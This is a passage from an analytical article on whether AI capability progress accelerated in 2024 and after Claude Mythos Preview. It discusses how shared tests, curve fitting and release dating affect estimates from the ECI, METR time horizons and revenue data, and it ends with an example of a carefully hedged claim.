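The 2024 case suggests four steps for anyone with two measures that seem to agree.

1. List what they share. The maths index uses tests that are also in the ECI, and all four of Epoch AI's measures rely on a logistic curve. They also cover many of the same models. Three measures that agree are therefore worth less than three independent ones.

2. Refit without each source. Leave out one test, one company or one type of task at a time. If METR's bend stays in late 2024 without the single-step tasks, the join between the two kinds of task didn't cause it. For the ECI, one could use only tests from before 2024. Lewis didn't try refitting on a subset of tests, because having less data could hide a real bend. Removing the same number of tests at random would show how much of the change comes from having less data.

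3. Compare a measure built another way. OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat in 2024, so better pretraining probably didn't cause the speed-up. Revenue doesn't depend on test design. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. But a total can accelerate when none of its parts do. Suppose one company earns $9 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second.

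4. See whether the break moves. If a change in training caused it, each company's break should come when that company changed its training. If the tests caused it, the break should come at about the same score for every company, so companies that are behind should reach it later.

### Did Mythos mark another acceleration?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, some people thought another speed-up had begun. Estimates of how far the model was ahead of the earlier trend vary widely. The Cyber ECI estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), and the others come from *How good is Mythos?*, published a month after the announcement.

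| Measure | Months ahead of trend | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the ECI | 5 to 7 | – |
| Public ECI, using Epoch AI's tests | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| Public ECI, with some tests replaced or added | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Several cybersecurity tests pooled | 0.75 | 2.6 at the 90th percentile |
| Epoch AI's Cyber ECI | 7 | 3 to 13 |

Anthropic's chart includes only its own models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* relays Naam's argument that Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's and were now narrowly ahead. If so, Mythos would be a jump for Anthropic but not for AI as a whole. Ryan Greenblatt disputes that Naam's analysis is meaningful.

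The result on Anthropic's index also depends on where one puts the bend. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method, progress sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.28 depending on that choice, and most of the tests were too easy to measure Mythos precisely.

Todd contrasted Anthropic's index with an outside estimate that put Mythos on trend on the public ECI. A commenter pointed out that the estimate was converted from Anthropic's own scores. The two charts therefore compared the same measurements with different groups of models.

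*How good is Mythos?* calculated a score from published test results. Leaving out one programming test, SWE-bench Pro, lowered the higher of its two estimates by 0.9 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. The choice of date matters more. The analysis dated Mythos from its announcement but other models from their general release. If Mythos's general release came two months after its announcement, using that later date would eliminate a two-month lead.

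The two cybersecurity estimates differ partly because they measure slightly different models. Epoch AI explains that some early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview and that several tests were nearly saturated. Its own index includes newer, harder tests, most of which involve exploiting known software flaws. On this evidence, Mythos was a large advance in exploiting flaws and a much smaller one in general ability.

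The surge in newly disclosed flaws is not clearly independent confirmation, because Anthropic was also giving organisations up to $100 million in credits to search for them. Using Mythos, the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, found only one minor flaw in its code, but earlier AI tools may already have found the rest.

Even a real acceleration needn't come from AI doing research. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that AI had not helped significantly with that work. It also notes that only earlier models could have contributed to progress up to Mythos, because Mythos didn't exist yet.

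Later data show the same split between companies. METR's October assessment found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but an analysis that included other developers' models put the speedup at a factor of 1.4. The highest score on the public ECI rose 13 points between June and November 2026, compared with 11 in the ten months before. This could be the start of a wider acceleration, but the rise depends on very few models, and METR's estimate of the doubling time for time horizons hardly changed between January and November.

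### A model statement

A careful claim about 2024 names its measure and scale, the periods it compares, its uncertainty and the result on a second measure:

The record ECI score rose by about 1.9 times as many points per year from April 2024 to December 2025 as from December 2021 to April 2024 (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.1). This comparison assumes that each ECI point represents the same gain in capability. The doubling rate of METR's 50% time horizon also rose in 2024, by about 40%, but the two measures may share a flaw. An index based on WeirdML showed no speed-up, though it has little data from before reasoning models.
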